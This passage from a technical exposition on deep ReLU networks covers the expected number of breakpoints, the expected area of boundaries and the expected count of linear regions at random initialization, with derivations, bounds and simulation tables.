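For s = 1 and the interval from −1 to 1, the expected number of breakpoints per neuron in layer l is (2/π)·arctan(√(2/l)), which is 0.61 in the first layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.44 in the third. With 64 neurons in each layer, the expected total is about 99 breakpoints in the interval, out of 192 on the whole line. One layer of 192 neurons would have about 117 in the same interval, so the deeper network has fewer regions there.

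The missing breakpoints lie farther from zero. Half of a layer's breakpoints lie within s·√(l/2) of zero, which is 0.71 for the first layer and 1.22 for the third. Each layer adds its own random biases to the pre-activations, so the input must be larger to outweigh them. Deeper layers therefore have a lower density of breakpoints near zero and a higher density far away.

Kogan and colleagues use the expected count to define a sparsity measure that depends on the function a network has to represent. They divide the expected number of regions by the smallest number of straight pieces that can approximate the function within a chosen tolerance. For example, approximating x² on this interval to within 0.001 takes at least 23 pieces, and the three-layer network has about 100 expected regions there, so the ratio is 4.3. Two architectures with different parameter counts have the same ratio if their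 expected numbers of regions are equal. But the ratio is based on an average over random networks, so it describes an architecture at the start of training and may not reflect how the regions are used after training.

### Lost switches and simulations

The density counts all switches of hidden neurons, including the few that don't affect the output because a later layer is entirely off. Özkan and Hirsch bound the expected number of such switches by adding up, over the later layers, the probability 2⁻ⁿ that all n neurons in a layer are off. With three layers of 64 neurons, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁷ for the whole line.

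The loss is noticeable only in very narrow networks. In a network with five layers of four neurons each, a first-layer switch has to pass through four later layers, each of which blocks it with probability 1/16, so it reaches the output with probability (15/16)⁴, or about 77%.

To see how well the wide-network formula works at ordinary widths, Özkan and Hirsch simulated between 500 and 2,000 random networks of each shape. They located every breakpoint between −1 and 1 exactly, by solving a linear equation for each neuron in each cell. The biases had variance 1 and the weights variance 1/n, half of He's value. These are some of the results:

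| Widths of the hidden layers | Predicted regions | Average in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33 | 33.08 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 |

For a single hidden layer, the prediction is exact at every width. The deeper networks had slightly fewer regions than predicted, by at most about one region. The networks in the last two rows have the same 192 neurons in a different order, and the one with the wider first layer has more regions in this interval, as the formula predicts.

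### Does a longer output curve mean more regions?

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) concluded in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* that the complexity of random networks grows exponentially with depth, but their argument fails for ReLU networks with He initialization. They moved an input along a curve and measured the length of the curve that each layer's outputs traced. The argument that the number of regions also grows exponentially assumes that random networks stretch curves exponentially and that longer curves cross more region boundaries, and neither assumption holds for these networks.

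The first step uses Raghu and colleagues' lower bound on the expected length of a curve after it passes through the network. For ReLU layers of width k and weights of variance σ²/k, the bound grows by a factor of σ√k/√(k+1) per layer. He initialization corresponds to σ = √2, so for k = 64 the factor is 1.40, and the bound would grow almost 900-fold over 20 layers.

*Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) traced this growth to a missing 2. The last line of the original proof has a factor of σ√k/(2√(k+1)) per layer. Raghu and colleagues dropped the 2 as if it were a harmless constant, but the bound raises the whole factor to the power of the depth. With the 2 restored, the factor for He initialization is 0.70, and the lower bound after 20 layers is less than a thousandth of the original length. A bound that small is compatible with growth, shrinkage or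 no change. Raghu and colleagues confirmed the error in correspondence.

Hanin and colleagues then worked out the expected length itself. A network stretches a tiny piece of the input curve by some factor, and the square of that factor is a product of independent random terms, one for each layer. Under He initialization each hidden layer's term averages exactly 1. For a network with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the expected length of the output curve, per unit of input length, is approximately

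K · √(n_out/n_in) · exp(−(5/8)(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L)),

where n₁, …, n_L are the widths of the hidden layers and K is a constant slightly below 1 that depends only on n_out. Three layers of 64 make the expected length about 3% shorter, and 20 such layers make it about 18% shorter. The variance does not grow with depth either: it is at most n_out/n_in. In experiments with 500 random initializations for each architecture, the average lengths closely followed the prediction, and narrower networks shrank the curve faster.

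Raghu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their own experiments. A convolutional network with σ² = 2 showed no exponential growth at initialization, although its curves lengthened during training.

Larger weights stretch curves exponentially with depth. If every weight is c times as large, the expected length is multiplied by c once for each layer of weights, including the output layer. But the second step of the argument, from longer curves to more boundary crossings, fails for ReLU networks even when the first step holds. Multiplying every weight by c, the first layer's biases by c, the second layer's by c², and so on makes every pre-activation in layer l c^l times as large. None of them changes sign, so all the region boundaries stay where they were, while the output curve can become arbitrarily long as c increases.

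Raghu and colleagues proved a link between length and switches only for another activation function, hard tanh, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to that range. They also assumed weights so large that nearly every neuron outputs −1 or 1. Because hard tanh outputs are confined to that range, a long curve must turn back repeatedly, and each turn requires a switch. A ReLU network can instead lengthen a curve by making it steeper, without additional switches.

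The scaling argument changes the biases along with the weights, which random initialization would not normally do. With biases of fixed size, the general formula of Özkan and Hirsch gives the effect of the weights alone. Let the weights have variance γ/n, so that He initialization is γ = 2. In layer l the variance of the slope becomes B_l = γ(γ/2)^(l−1), and the part of the pre-activation's variance that comes from the biases becomes A_l = s²(1 + γ/2 + … + (γ/2)^(l−1)). The density is

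√(A_l·B_l) / (π(A_l + B_l·t²)).

This is again a Cauchy density, and it integrates to 1 whatever the value of γ. Weight variance therefore has no effect on the expected number of breakpoints over the whole line in a wide network. It only moves them closer to zero or farther away. For three layers of 64 with s = 1, the formula gives:

| γ | Expected length, relative to He | Breakpoints from −1 to 1 | Breakpoints on the whole line |
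|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 68 | 192 |
| 2 (He) | 1 | 99 | 192 |
| 4 | 4 | 127 | 192 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 183 | 192 |

In the last row, the weights are ten times as large as under He initialization and the output curve is 10,000 times as long, but the number of breakpoints in the interval less than doubles. The number of breakpoints also does not grow exponentially with depth. When γ is above 2, the number of breakpoints that each additional neuron contributes in the interval levels off at (2/π)·arctan(√(γ−2)/s), which is always less than 1.

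### Where the breakpoints lie

The density of boundaries near a particular input depends on the size of the biases, so a count of about N along the whole line is a poor guide to it. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along infinite lines through the origin and a random MNIST training image, using biases with a standard deviation of 0.001. At initialization they found very close to one region per neuron, as the theory predicts, but almost none of those regions were near the image.

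With 784 inputs, the slope of a first-layer neuron along such a line has variance 2/784 instead of 2, so half of layer l's breakpoints lie within s·√(392·l) of the origin. For s = 0.001, this distance is 0.020 in the first layer and 0.034 in the third. Of the 192 expected breakpoints in the running example, about 159 lie within 0.1 of the origin and about three lie more than 1 away. An MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 is typically about 9 from the origin, where the line crosses roughly one boundary every 48 units.

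Some lines miss the origin, passing it at a distance r, and t is then measured from the line's closest point to the origin. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation at that point already includes a random contribution with variance 2r²/d, where d is the number of inputs, which acts like a larger bias. In the general formula, B_l becomes 2/d and A_l becomes ls² + 2r²/d. If the biases are tiny, the density at the closest point is about 1/(πr) per neuron in every layer.

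Özkan and Hirsch tested this version of the formula on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 30 features per tumor sample. They used He initialization with a bias variance of 0.1 and counted switches along segments between pairs of samples. For three layers of 64 neurons, the formula predicts an average of 104.2 switches on segments from a benign to a malignant sample, and they measured 103.0, with a standard error of 4.0. The predictions were similarly close for three other architectures and for segments within a class. They also checked whether each switch changed the slope of the output, in both untrained and trained networks. The number of switches matched the number of detected slope changes in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements, and the six exceptions were due to slope changes too small for the test to detect.

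Applied to the running example at a digit 9 units from the origin, the same formula shows how much the direction of the line can matter:

| Standard deviation of the biases | Whole line | Per unit length at the digit, on the line through the origin | Per unit length at the digit, at right angles to that line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 192 | 0.02 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 192 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

With the small biases, the regions around the digit are almost cones with their tips at the origin. Making the whole image brighter or darker moves the input along its cone and rarely crosses a boundary. A change of the same size at right angles to that direction moves the input across the cones and through more than 300 times as many boundaries. When the biases have a standard deviation of 1, changes in the two directions cross nearly the same number of boundaries.

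## Expected area of region boundaries per unit volume

With two or more inputs, region boundaries are lines or surfaces instead of isolated points, so boundary density (expected area per unit volume) replaces breakpoints per unit length.

Hanin and Rolnick proved an exact formula for the expected area and derived simple upper and lower bounds from it. For the running example with MNIST images and very small biases, the upper bound is hundreds of times too high. A more explicit formula by Özkan and Hirsch gives about 1.2 units of area per neuron.

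### The boundary-area formula

In this formula z(x) leaves out the bias, as in the distance formula, and the neuron is on when z(x) exceeds b_z. For a bounded set K of inputs, the expected area of region boundary inside K is

Σ over neurons ∫_K E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ · p_z(z(x)) · 1_z(x) ] dx.

Here p_z is the probability density of the neuron's bias. The factor 1_z(x) is 1 if some path leads from the neuron to the output through later neurons that are all on at x, and 0 otherwise.

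A neuron therefore contributes a lot of boundary near x if its weighted sum is steep there and its bias is likely to be close to that sum. With one input, the first two factors are the steepness and bias density from the previous section. The last factor excludes switches that don't affect the output, such as those that first-layer neurons make inside the toy network's hexagon when the output is h₄.

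The theorem requires only that the weights have a joint probability density and that any group of biases have one conditional on all the other parameters. This excludes networks with all biases set to zero, but the weights need not be normal or independent, and the layers need not be wide. The formula also extends to other piecewise linear activation functions. If the function has T breakpoints, each neuron contributes T terms instead of one.

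### Deriving the formula

The region boundary is the union of the neurons' bent hyperplanes, minus the parts where the neuron has no open path to the output. If no neuron with an open path to the output switches near x, the same paths contribute to the gradient everywhere near x, so the gradient cannot jump at x. If such a neuron switches at x, the gradient jumps, because exact cancellation has probability zero. Two bent hyperplanes almost always meet in a set of dimension d−2, which has no area, so we can add up the areas of the neurons' parts of the boundary without double counting.

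What remains is the expected area of one bent hyperplane. It is the set where z(x) = b_z, so it is a contour of the function z at a random height. The co-area formula relates the areas of all the contours to the steepness of the function:

∫ area of {x in K : z(x) = t} dt = ∫_K ‖∇z(x)‖ dx.

Contour lines on a map behave this way. On a slope of steepness m, lines drawn at height intervals of δ are δ/m apart, so the length of contour per unit area is m/δ, which is proportional to the steepness.

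The toy network illustrates both sides of the formula. Its second-layer neuron has the weighted sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃, and the hexagon is the contour where this sum equals 1. At a height t between 0 and 1, the contour is a smaller hexagon with perimeter (2 + √2)(1 + 2t). As t falls to 0, the hexagon shrinks to the triangle, whose perimeter is 3.41. If t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average perimeter is 6.83.

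We can get the same number without drawing the hexagons. Between the triangle and the large hexagon, the weighted sum has slope 1 over a total area of 4 and slope √2 over a total area of 2. Multiplying each area by its slope and adding gives 4 + 2√2 ≈ 6.83.

For a general bias distribution, we weight the contour at height t by the bias density p_z(t), which turns the right-hand side into ∫_K ‖∇z(x)‖ p_z(z(x)) dx. This works because z(x) depends only on earlier layers, so changing the neuron's bias changes the contour but not the function z. The bias affects later layers, but not at points on the contour, because the neuron outputs zero there whatever its bias. Averaging over all the other weights and biases completes the proof.

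The co-area step requires only the biases to be random. With almost any fixed weights, the same calculation gives the boundary density of a single trained network with a little noise added to its biases. This is the setting of Patel and Montúfar's local complexity.

### Edges and vertices

In three dimensions, region boundaries consist of faces, which meet along edges, which meet at vertices. One neuron switches on a face, two on an edge and three at a vertex. In general, the inputs at which exactly k neurons switch form pieces of dimension d−k. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives the expected size of these pieces too:

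Σ over sets of k neurons ∫_K E[ V(x) · p(z₁(x), …, z_k(x)) · 1(x) ] dx.

Here p is the joint density of the k biases, and 1(x) is 1 if all k neurons reach the output. V(x) is the k-dimensional volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the k gradients. For two neurons, it is the area of a parallelogram, ‖∇z₁‖ · ‖∇z₂‖ · sin θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. The factor sin θ appears because nearly parallel boundaries seldom meet within a small area.

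We can check the formula on two first-layer neurons with two inputs, whose boundaries are random lines in a plane that meet exactly once. With He initialization and normal biases of standard deviation s, the formula gives s / (2π(s² + r²)^(3/2)) expected vertices per unit area at distance r from the origin. This density integrates to 1 over the whole plane for every s, which matches the single intersection.

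### The upper and lower bounds

When the weights and biases are independent, we can bound the two main factors separately. The boundary density is then at most

N · C_grad · C_bias,

where C_bias is the highest value of the bias density and C_grad is an upper bound on the typical size of a neuron's gradient. For pieces on which k neurons switch, the bound becomes C(N, k) · (C_grad · C_bias)^k, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N.

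For normal biases with standard deviation s, C_bias is 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.4/s. Halving the spread of the biases therefore doubles the bound.

The gradient constant is less simple. Under He initialization, the mean of ‖∇z(x)‖² is exactly 2 for every neuron at every input, however deep the neuron is. The mean of ‖∇z(x)‖ is therefore at most √2, so for boundary area we can use C_grad = √2 at any depth. Hanin and Rolnick's general estimate does depend on depth:

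C_grad ≤ C · exp(C · (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L)),

where n₁, …, n_L are the widths of the hidden layers and C depends only on the weight distribution. If all L layers have width n, the sum is L/n, so the ratio of depth to width determines the size of the bound.

The bounds for edges and vertices depend on depth because they involve products of several gradients, and so require higher moments. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) works out how these moments behave. A gradient in a deep network is a product of random matrices, one per layer, and each layer multiplies its squared length by a random factor close to 1. The logarithm of the squared length is therefore a sum of small random terms and is approximately normal. For normally distributed weights, its variance β is about five times the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers the gradient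 passes through. The average of ‖∇z‖²/2 stays at 1, but the average of its k-th power is about exp(k(k−1)β/2).

For a third-layer neuron in the running example, β is about 10/64, or 0.16, and the gradient varies little. For a neuron in the twentieth layer of a network of width 64, β is about 1.5. The median of ‖∇z‖² is then 0.95, but a minority of much larger values keeps the mean at 2. The mean of ‖∇z‖⁴ is about 17.6, compared with 4 if the gradient did not vary. A bound on vertices has to allow for these large gradients.

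This variability has the opposite effect on boundary area. It lowers the mean of ‖∇z‖ to about √2 · exp(−β/8), which is 17% below √2 in the twentieth layer and 2% below it in the third. Random networks shorten the curves that pass through them by the same factor, exp(−β/8).

The lower bound on boundary density is N · c_bias, where c_bias is the smallest value of the bias density between −η and η. This range must be wide enough to contain a typical weighted sum, so η grows with the size of the inputs and with the biases of the earlier layers. Hanin and Rolnick's proof also produces an unspecified constant factor that the stated bound omits, so the bound indicates how the area grows with N but can't be used to calculate a minimum area.

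### Why small biases make the upper bound loose

The biases in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments have a standard deviation of 0.001, so C_bias is about 399. With C_grad = √2, the upper bound is 564 units of area per neuron, or about 108,000 for the 192 neurons of the running example. The lower bound at a typical digit is below 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰ per neuron, because η is more than 100 standard deviations from the peak of the bias density. The actual boundary area per unit volume could be almost anywhere between these bounds.

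Their measurements rule out values near the top of this range at typical inputs. During training, the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. If the boundaries were as dense as the upper bound allows and were placed at random, the average distance would be about 0.0009/N.

The bound is loose because it uses the maximum of the bias density, as if the weighted sum were always at the peak. For a first-layer neuron and an all-black image, the weighted sum is at the peak, because every pixel is zero and so the sum is zero. The boundary density there is about 564 per first-layer neuron, so a bound that holds for every input cannot be much lower.

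For a typical MNIST digit, by contrast, the mean squared pixel value is about 0.112, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With He initialization, a first-layer weighted sum then has variance 2 × 0.112 = 0.224 and standard deviation 0.47. The bias density is close to its peak only when this sum is within 0.001 of zero, which happens in about one in 600 networks.

Both the random weights and the random biases therefore smooth the count. The bias density at z(x), averaged over the weights, equals the probability density of z(x) − b_z at zero. This difference is normal with variance 0.224 + s², so for s = 0.001 its density at zero is 0.84, compared with the bias density's maximum of 399. Multiplying 0.84 by a gradient of about √2 gives 1.19 units of area per unit volume for each first-layer neuron.

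### An explicit density for every layer

Özkan and Hirsch extend this calculation to deeper layers. In the notation of their one-dimensional formula, He initialization gives a bias contribution A_l = l·s² and a slope variance B_l = 2/d in every direction. At an input x, the pre-activation, now including its bias, has variance S = A_l + B_l‖x‖². The boundary density per neuron in layer l is

E‖g‖ / √(2πS),

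where g has the distribution of the neuron's gradient when its pre-activation at x is zero. The components of g are independent normal variables with mean zero. Their variance is B_l in the d−1 directions at right angles to x, and only A_l·B_l/S in the direction of x itself. The radial component is smaller because, with small biases, a pre-activation that is zero at x is also close to zero along the whole ray from the origin through x. With one input only the radial component exists, and the formula reduces to the density of breakpoints on a line.

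The proof follows the same steps as in one dimension, but uses the co-area argument instead of counting zeros within each cell. The total expected area in a bounded convex set is the sum of the layers' contributions plus an error that grows more slowly than N.

Özkan and Hirsch tested the formula on 40 random networks of each shape, using the ball of radius 1 around the origin and variance 1 for the biases and first-layer weights. The later weights had variance 1/n, half of He's value. Instead of measuring surfaces directly, they counted how often 300 random chords through the ball crossed a boundary. Crofton's formula converts the average number of crossings into area. These are the results for networks with more than one layer, where the formula is an approximation:

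| Inputs | Widths of the hidden layers | Predicted area | Measured area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 32 | 64.34 | 61.23 ± 1.16 |
| 2 | 24, 24, 24 | 61.81 | 59.87 ± 1.39 |
| 3 | 32, 32 | 107.83 | 108.30 ± 1.84 |
| 3 | 24, 24, 24 | 103.80 | 104.42 ± 2.44 |
| 5 | 32, 32 | 178.13 | 178.63 ± 2.78 |
| 5 | 24, 24, 24 | 171.86 | 167.43 ± 3.35 |

The largest gap is about 5%, for a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. These networks are narrow, so the approximation already works well at moderate width.

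### The density at an MNIST digit

With 784 inputs, the length of g hardly varies from one random network to the next, and it is close to √2. If q is the mean squared pixel value of the image, the density per neuron in layer l is therefore approximately

1 / √(π(l·s² + 2q)).

For s = 0.001 and q = 0.112, this is 1.19 in all three layers. The table compares the resulting totals for the running example with the upper bound:

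| Standard deviation of the biases | Upper bound | Density at an all-black image | Density at a typical digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 108,000 | 82,000 | 229 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 825 | 219 |
| 1 | 108 | 82 | 77 |

When the biases have a standard deviation of 1, the upper bound is only 1.4 times the calculated density at a digit. When the standard deviation is 0.001, the bound is about 470 times the calculated density at a digit but still close to the density at a black image.

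These densities are calculated from the formula, not taken from published measurements, and they go beyond what Özkan and Hirsch proved. Their theorem fixes the number of inputs and layers while the widths grow, whereas the running example has 784 inputs and layers of 64 neurons. The formula is exact for the first layer at any width. In the second layer, a neuron's gradient is a combination of the weight vectors of the roughly 32 first-layer neurons that are on, so it cannot point in every direction in the 784-dimensional input space, as the limiting formula requires. But the mean squares of the gradient and the pre-activation are the same at every width, which suggests that 1.2 is still a good estimate.

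Hanin and Rolnick informally summarize their result as a boundary density of approximately N. The constant is close to 1 for MNIST because of the pixel scale. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it would be about 0.005.

They also conclude that the average size of the boundary depends on the number of neurons but not on depth. The explicit formula agrees when the biases are as small as theirs, giving 229 at a typical digit for both one layer of 192 neurons and three layers of 64. With s = 1, it gives 98 for the single layer but only 77 for the three layers, because the biases accumulate from layer to layer.

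### Bent boundaries have the same average area as flat ones

The value of 1.19 also has a geometric explanation. When the biases are negligible, every neuron's boundary is a cone with its tip at the origin. In the first layer this cone is a flat hyperplane. In later layers it is bent, possibly many times, so one might expect it to have more area.

Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks in the limit of infinite width, with inputs on a sphere of radius 1. For a broad class of activation functions, they proved that the expected area of the set where the output is zero is κ^(L/2) times the area of a hyperplane's intersection with the sphere. Here L is the number of hidden layers, and κ measures how strongly one layer amplifies small differences between inputs. As depth increases, the expected area shrinks toward zero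 if κ is below 1 and grows exponentially if κ is above 1. For ReLU networks without biases, κ is exactly 1, so depth does not change the expected area in this limit.

Özkan and Hirsch's density approaches c_d/‖x‖ in every layer far from the origin, or at any fixed distance from it when the biases are tiny. The constant c_d depends only on the number of inputs. Integrating this limit over all directions gives exactly the area that Di Lillo and colleagues found for κ = 1. For 784 inputs, c_d is about 11.2, and a typical digit is about 9.4 from the origin, so the density there is again 1.19.

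For networks with two or more inputs, the density falls so slowly with distance that the total boundary area over the whole input space is infinite, whereas a network with one input has a finite total of about N breakpoints on the whole line. Boundary area is therefore meaningful only within a bounded set or per unit volume.

### Boundary density and crossings along a line

With more than one input, a boundary density of 229 means that a line in a random direction crosses fewer than 229 boundaries per unit length on average. A line crosses the most boundaries when it runs at right angles to them, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly parallel to almost any given surface. To convert area per unit volume into average crossings per unit length, we multiply by the average of |cos φ|, where φ is the angle between a random direction and the surface's normal. This average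 is 1 with one input, 0.64 with two and about 0.029 with 784.

A line in a random direction through a typical digit therefore crosses about 6.5 boundaries per unit length. This is consistent with the 6.8 crossings found earlier for a digit 9 units from the origin, on a line perpendicular to the ray through that digit. An input that moves in a random direction crosses few of the boundaries around it, even though the nearest one may be very close in another direction.

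## Expected number of whole regions per unit volume

In the first section's example, a grid of five by five lines had as much boundary as ten parallel lines but 25 more regions, one for each crossing point. So to count whole regions, we need to know how often boundaries cross.

If a line through input space crosses on the order of N boundaries per unit length, a typical region is about 1/N across, which suggests that about N^d regions fit into a unit of d-dimensional volume. Hanin and Rolnick stated this rough estimate without proof in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. Later in 2019, they proved an upper bound of the same form in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

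### The theorem

Take a cube in input space whose side is longer than some minimum δ₀. The expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(TN)^d / d! if N ≥ d,

2^N if N ≤ d.

The second line is just the number of conceivable activation patterns. T and δ₀ depend on the network only through the gradient constant C_grad and the bias constant C_bias. The theorem makes four assumptions:

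1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases has a probability density, given all the weights and the other biases.
3. For every neuron, every input x and every m ≥ 1, the mean of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m.
4. For any k neurons, the joint density of their biases, given all the other parameters, is at most C_bias^k.

Normally distributed weights do not satisfy the third assumption as written. A normal variable can be arbitrarily large, so for any C_grad, the inequality fails when m is large enough. This matters little, because the proof only uses the inequality for m up to d. With two inputs and He initialization, C_grad = √2 is enough.

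### Counting regions by their corners

The proof is easiest to follow with two inputs and a square of side δ. Activation regions are convex, so each region that meets the square overlaps it in a convex polygon, and every polygon has at least one corner. That corner is a corner of the square, a point where a boundary crosses one of the square's sides, or a point inside the square where two boundaries cross. At these points zero, one and two neurons switch, respectively. All the other neurons keep their state nearby, so a point where k neurons switch touches at most 2^k regions. If boundaries cross the sides V₁ times and each other V₂ times inside the square, the number of regions is at most

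4 + 2V₁ + 4V₂.

The previous section's bound on vertices applies to V₂, so the expected number is at most C(N, 2) · (C_grad · C_bias)² per unit area. The bound on boundary length doesn't apply directly to V₁, because it requires a set with positive area and a side of the square has no area. Hanin and Rolnick therefore replace the side with a strip of width 2ε centered on it, where ε is tiny. Close to a crossing point the boundary is straight, so a disc of radius ε around the point contains boundary of length 2ε. The strip has an area of about 2εδ, so it contains an expected boundary length of at most about 2εδ · N · C_grad · C_bias. Dividing by 2ε gives at most N · C_grad · C_bias · δ expected crossings on each side.

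The argument is the same in d dimensions. A cube has C(d, k) · 2^(d−k) faces of dimension k, and each face contains on average at most C(N, k) · (C_grad · C_bias · δ)^k points where k neurons switch. Each of these points touches at most 2^k regions, so the expected number of regions in the cube is at most

2^d · Σ C(d, k) · C(N, k) · (C_grad · C_bias · δ)^k,

with k running from 0 to d. For a large enough cube, we can replace every power of δ by δ^d and bound the binomial coefficients, which leaves the single term (TNδ)^d / d!.

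### How large the constant is

Hanin and Rolnick do not compute T, but Tseran and Montúfar tracked the constants in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021), which adapts the proof to networks whose units output the largest of several linear functions. For ReLU networks, T is 32 · C_grad · C_bias, and the cube's side must be at least 1/(2 · C_grad · C_bias).

In the running example with two inputs and biases of standard deviation 1, C_grad · C_bias is 0.564 and T is about 18, so the theorem's upper bound is 6.0 million regions per unit area. The expected number in the entire plane is only about 18,500 (see the next subsection).

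Most of this excess comes from the final simplification. Before it, the sum for a unit square is 4 + 2 · 433 + 4 · 5,837, or about 24,200. Counting by corners adds more, because it counts a four-sided region four times. In the plane we can avoid this with an exact formula. Gaines and Bi proved that adding a neuron to the last layer creates exactly as many new regions as there are pieces in its bent hyperplane, once the other neurons' boundaries have cut it up. A curve that enters and leaves the square and meets c other boundaries on the way has c + 1 pieces, while a closed loop has c. Adding the neurons one at a time therefore gives

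regions = 1 + V₁/2 + V₂.

For the grid of lines, this is 1 + 20/2 + 25 = 36. With the same bounds on V₁ and V₂ as before, the expected number of regions in a unit square for the running example is at most about 6,050, a thousandth of the theorem's bound.

For the smallest cube that the proof covers, the bound is (16N)^d / d! whatever the weights and biases, so it is a poor estimate for any particular network. The theorem is more useful for showing that depth cannot make the average number of regions grow exponentially while the constants stay bounded.

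### Why every layer contributes about equally

An upper bound leaves open whether deep networks have fewer regions than shallow ones. Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that the average number of regions is about the same for both. Inside one region of the earlier layers, a neuron's boundary is part of a hyperplane perpendicular to the neuron's gradient ∇z. Under He initialization, the covariance matrix of this gradient is the same in every layer. In a wide network, the gradients of different neurons are only weakly correlated, so Hanin and Rolnick treat the boundaries as independent. A neuron in the tenth layer then divides the nearby input space in much the same way as a neuron in the first, and the total number of regions should be close to the one-layer count, which is about N^d/d! when N is much larger than d.

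For two-dimensional inputs, we can make this heuristic a calculation using the wide-network formulas from the previous sections. At any given input, the pre-activation and gradient of a neuron in layer l have the same joint distribution as those of a first-layer neuron with bias variance l·s² instead of s². Neurons in different layers are also nearly independent, because a later neuron depends on any one earlier neuron only through small weights. The density of crossing points at an input depends only on the two neurons' pre-activations and gradients there, so it is the same as for two random straight lines. Two such lines cross exactly once, so each pair of neurons contributes one crossing point on average over the whole plane, whichever layers they are in.

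The same comparison with straight lines gives each neuron an average of one curve that runs to infinity at both ends. The expected number of regions in the plane is then

1 + N + N(N−1)/2

at every depth, which is the number for a single layer. For N = 192, this is 18,529. In the unit square centered on the origin, the same formulas give about 1,500 regions for the three-layer network when the biases have a standard deviation of 1.

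This calculation is not a proof, because the theorem of Özkan and Hirsch covers the length of boundary in a bounded set as the widths grow, but not crossing points or the whole plane. With d inputs, the same reasoning gives C(N, d) expected vertices, since d random hyperplanes meet in a single point.

### Counts on planes

Measurements agree with the heuristic. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions exactly in infinite planes through the origin and two random MNIST training images, for networks of several shapes, and averaged over ten training runs with five planes per run. At initialization, the counts were approximately N²/2 for every shape. The formula for two inputs applies because a plane has only two coordinates, even in a 784-dimensional space.

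The experiments also included networks with only two inputs. Those with three layers of 32 neurons have N = 96 neurons in total, and before training they had about N²/2 = 4,608 regions. The exact formula for one layer of 96 neurons gives 4,657. A network near the maximum for the three-layer architecture would have had millions.

For the running example, N²/2 is 18,432. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick counted this network's regions inside a square through three MNIST images and reported on the order of N², or about 4 × 10⁴. That estimate omits the division by 2, so it supports the quadratic growth but does not test the constant.

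As with breakpoints on a line, we can infer little from the total about where the regions are. In a plane through the origin, with biases of standard deviation 0.001, half of the crossing points between first-layer neurons lie within 0.034 of the origin. By the same formulas, only about 55 of the 18,336 expected crossing points in the running example are as far from the origin as a typical digit. Hanin and Rolnick's plots show this pattern, with all the regions outside a small radius extending to infinity like slices of a pie.

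A plane that misses the origin looks very different, because it can cut an infinite cone in a small polygon. Its crossing points spread over a much larger area. If the biases are tiny, half of the crossing points lie within 1.7r of the plane's closest point to the origin, where r is the plane's distance from the origin. The same network can therefore appear to have huge regions or many small ones around an image, depending on which plane someone plots.

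### Zero biases

If all the biases are zero, no finite C_bias satisfies the theorem's fourth assumption. The bound becomes infinite as the biases shrink toward zero, but the number of regions does not. Hanin and Rolnick proved that setting all of a network's biases to zero never increases its total number of activation regions.

A ReLU network has at least as many regions as the same network with its biases set to zero. Without biases, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. If we pick one point inside each cone and move it outward along its ray, the original biases become small compared with the weighted sums. Far enough out, the original network has the same activation pattern at each point as the network without biases. These patterns are all different, so each point lies in a different region of the original network.

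With few inputs, removing the biases usually eliminates most of the regions. For one layer of N neurons whose hyperplanes all pass through the origin but are otherwise in general position, *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021) gives the count

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)].

With 192 neurons and two inputs, a ReLU layer without biases has at most 384 regions, compared with 18,529 for a layer with biases. This is because the neurons' boundaries all pass through the origin, and 192 lines through one point make 384 sectors and no bounded regions.

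For deeper networks without biases, Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that the number of regions should grow no faster than d · N^(d−1). Each region is a cone, so it meets the surface of a cube centered on the origin. That surface has 2d faces of dimension d−1, and each face should meet on the order of N^(d−1) regions. By this argument, removing the biases lowers the exponent of N by about one.

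### Rescaling the biases or the weights

Multiplying all the biases by a positive number c stretches the pattern of regions without changing their total number, because the rescaled network has the same activation pattern at cx as the original has at x.

Multiplying the biases by c therefore divides the number of regions per unit volume at corresponding points by c^d, where d is the number of inputs. With two inputs, making the biases ten times as large divides the number of regions per unit area by 100. The theorem's bound scales the same way, because it contains the d-th power of C_bias, which falls by a factor of c.

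The effect of larger weights is less obvious. Multiplying all the weights by c produces the same regions as dividing the biases in layer l by c^l, and because this factor differs between layers, the pattern does not simply shrink. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that the total number of regions stays approximately the same. In their tests on the two-input networks with 96 neurons, every weight scale gave about 4,608 regions at initialization. The comparison with straight lines also supports the conjecture, because two random lines cross once regardless of how steep their pre-activations are or how widely their biases vary.

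### How far "surprisingly few" goes

When a network has few inputs, the average number of regions is far smaller than the maximum. With two inputs, the running example averages about 18,500 regions, while the maximum is at least 2.47 billion.

The average grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Each additional input multiplies N^d/d! by N/(d+1), as long as N is much larger than d. With ten inputs, the one-layer formula for 192 neurons gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ regions. That is far below the 1.5 × 10²⁸ that a three-layer construction can reach, but the theorem does not establish this gap, because its bound is 2.1 × 10²⁸ even for the smallest cube. For a network of this size, the evidence that ten-input networks have few regions is the heuristic, which the published counts on planes do not test in ten dimensions.

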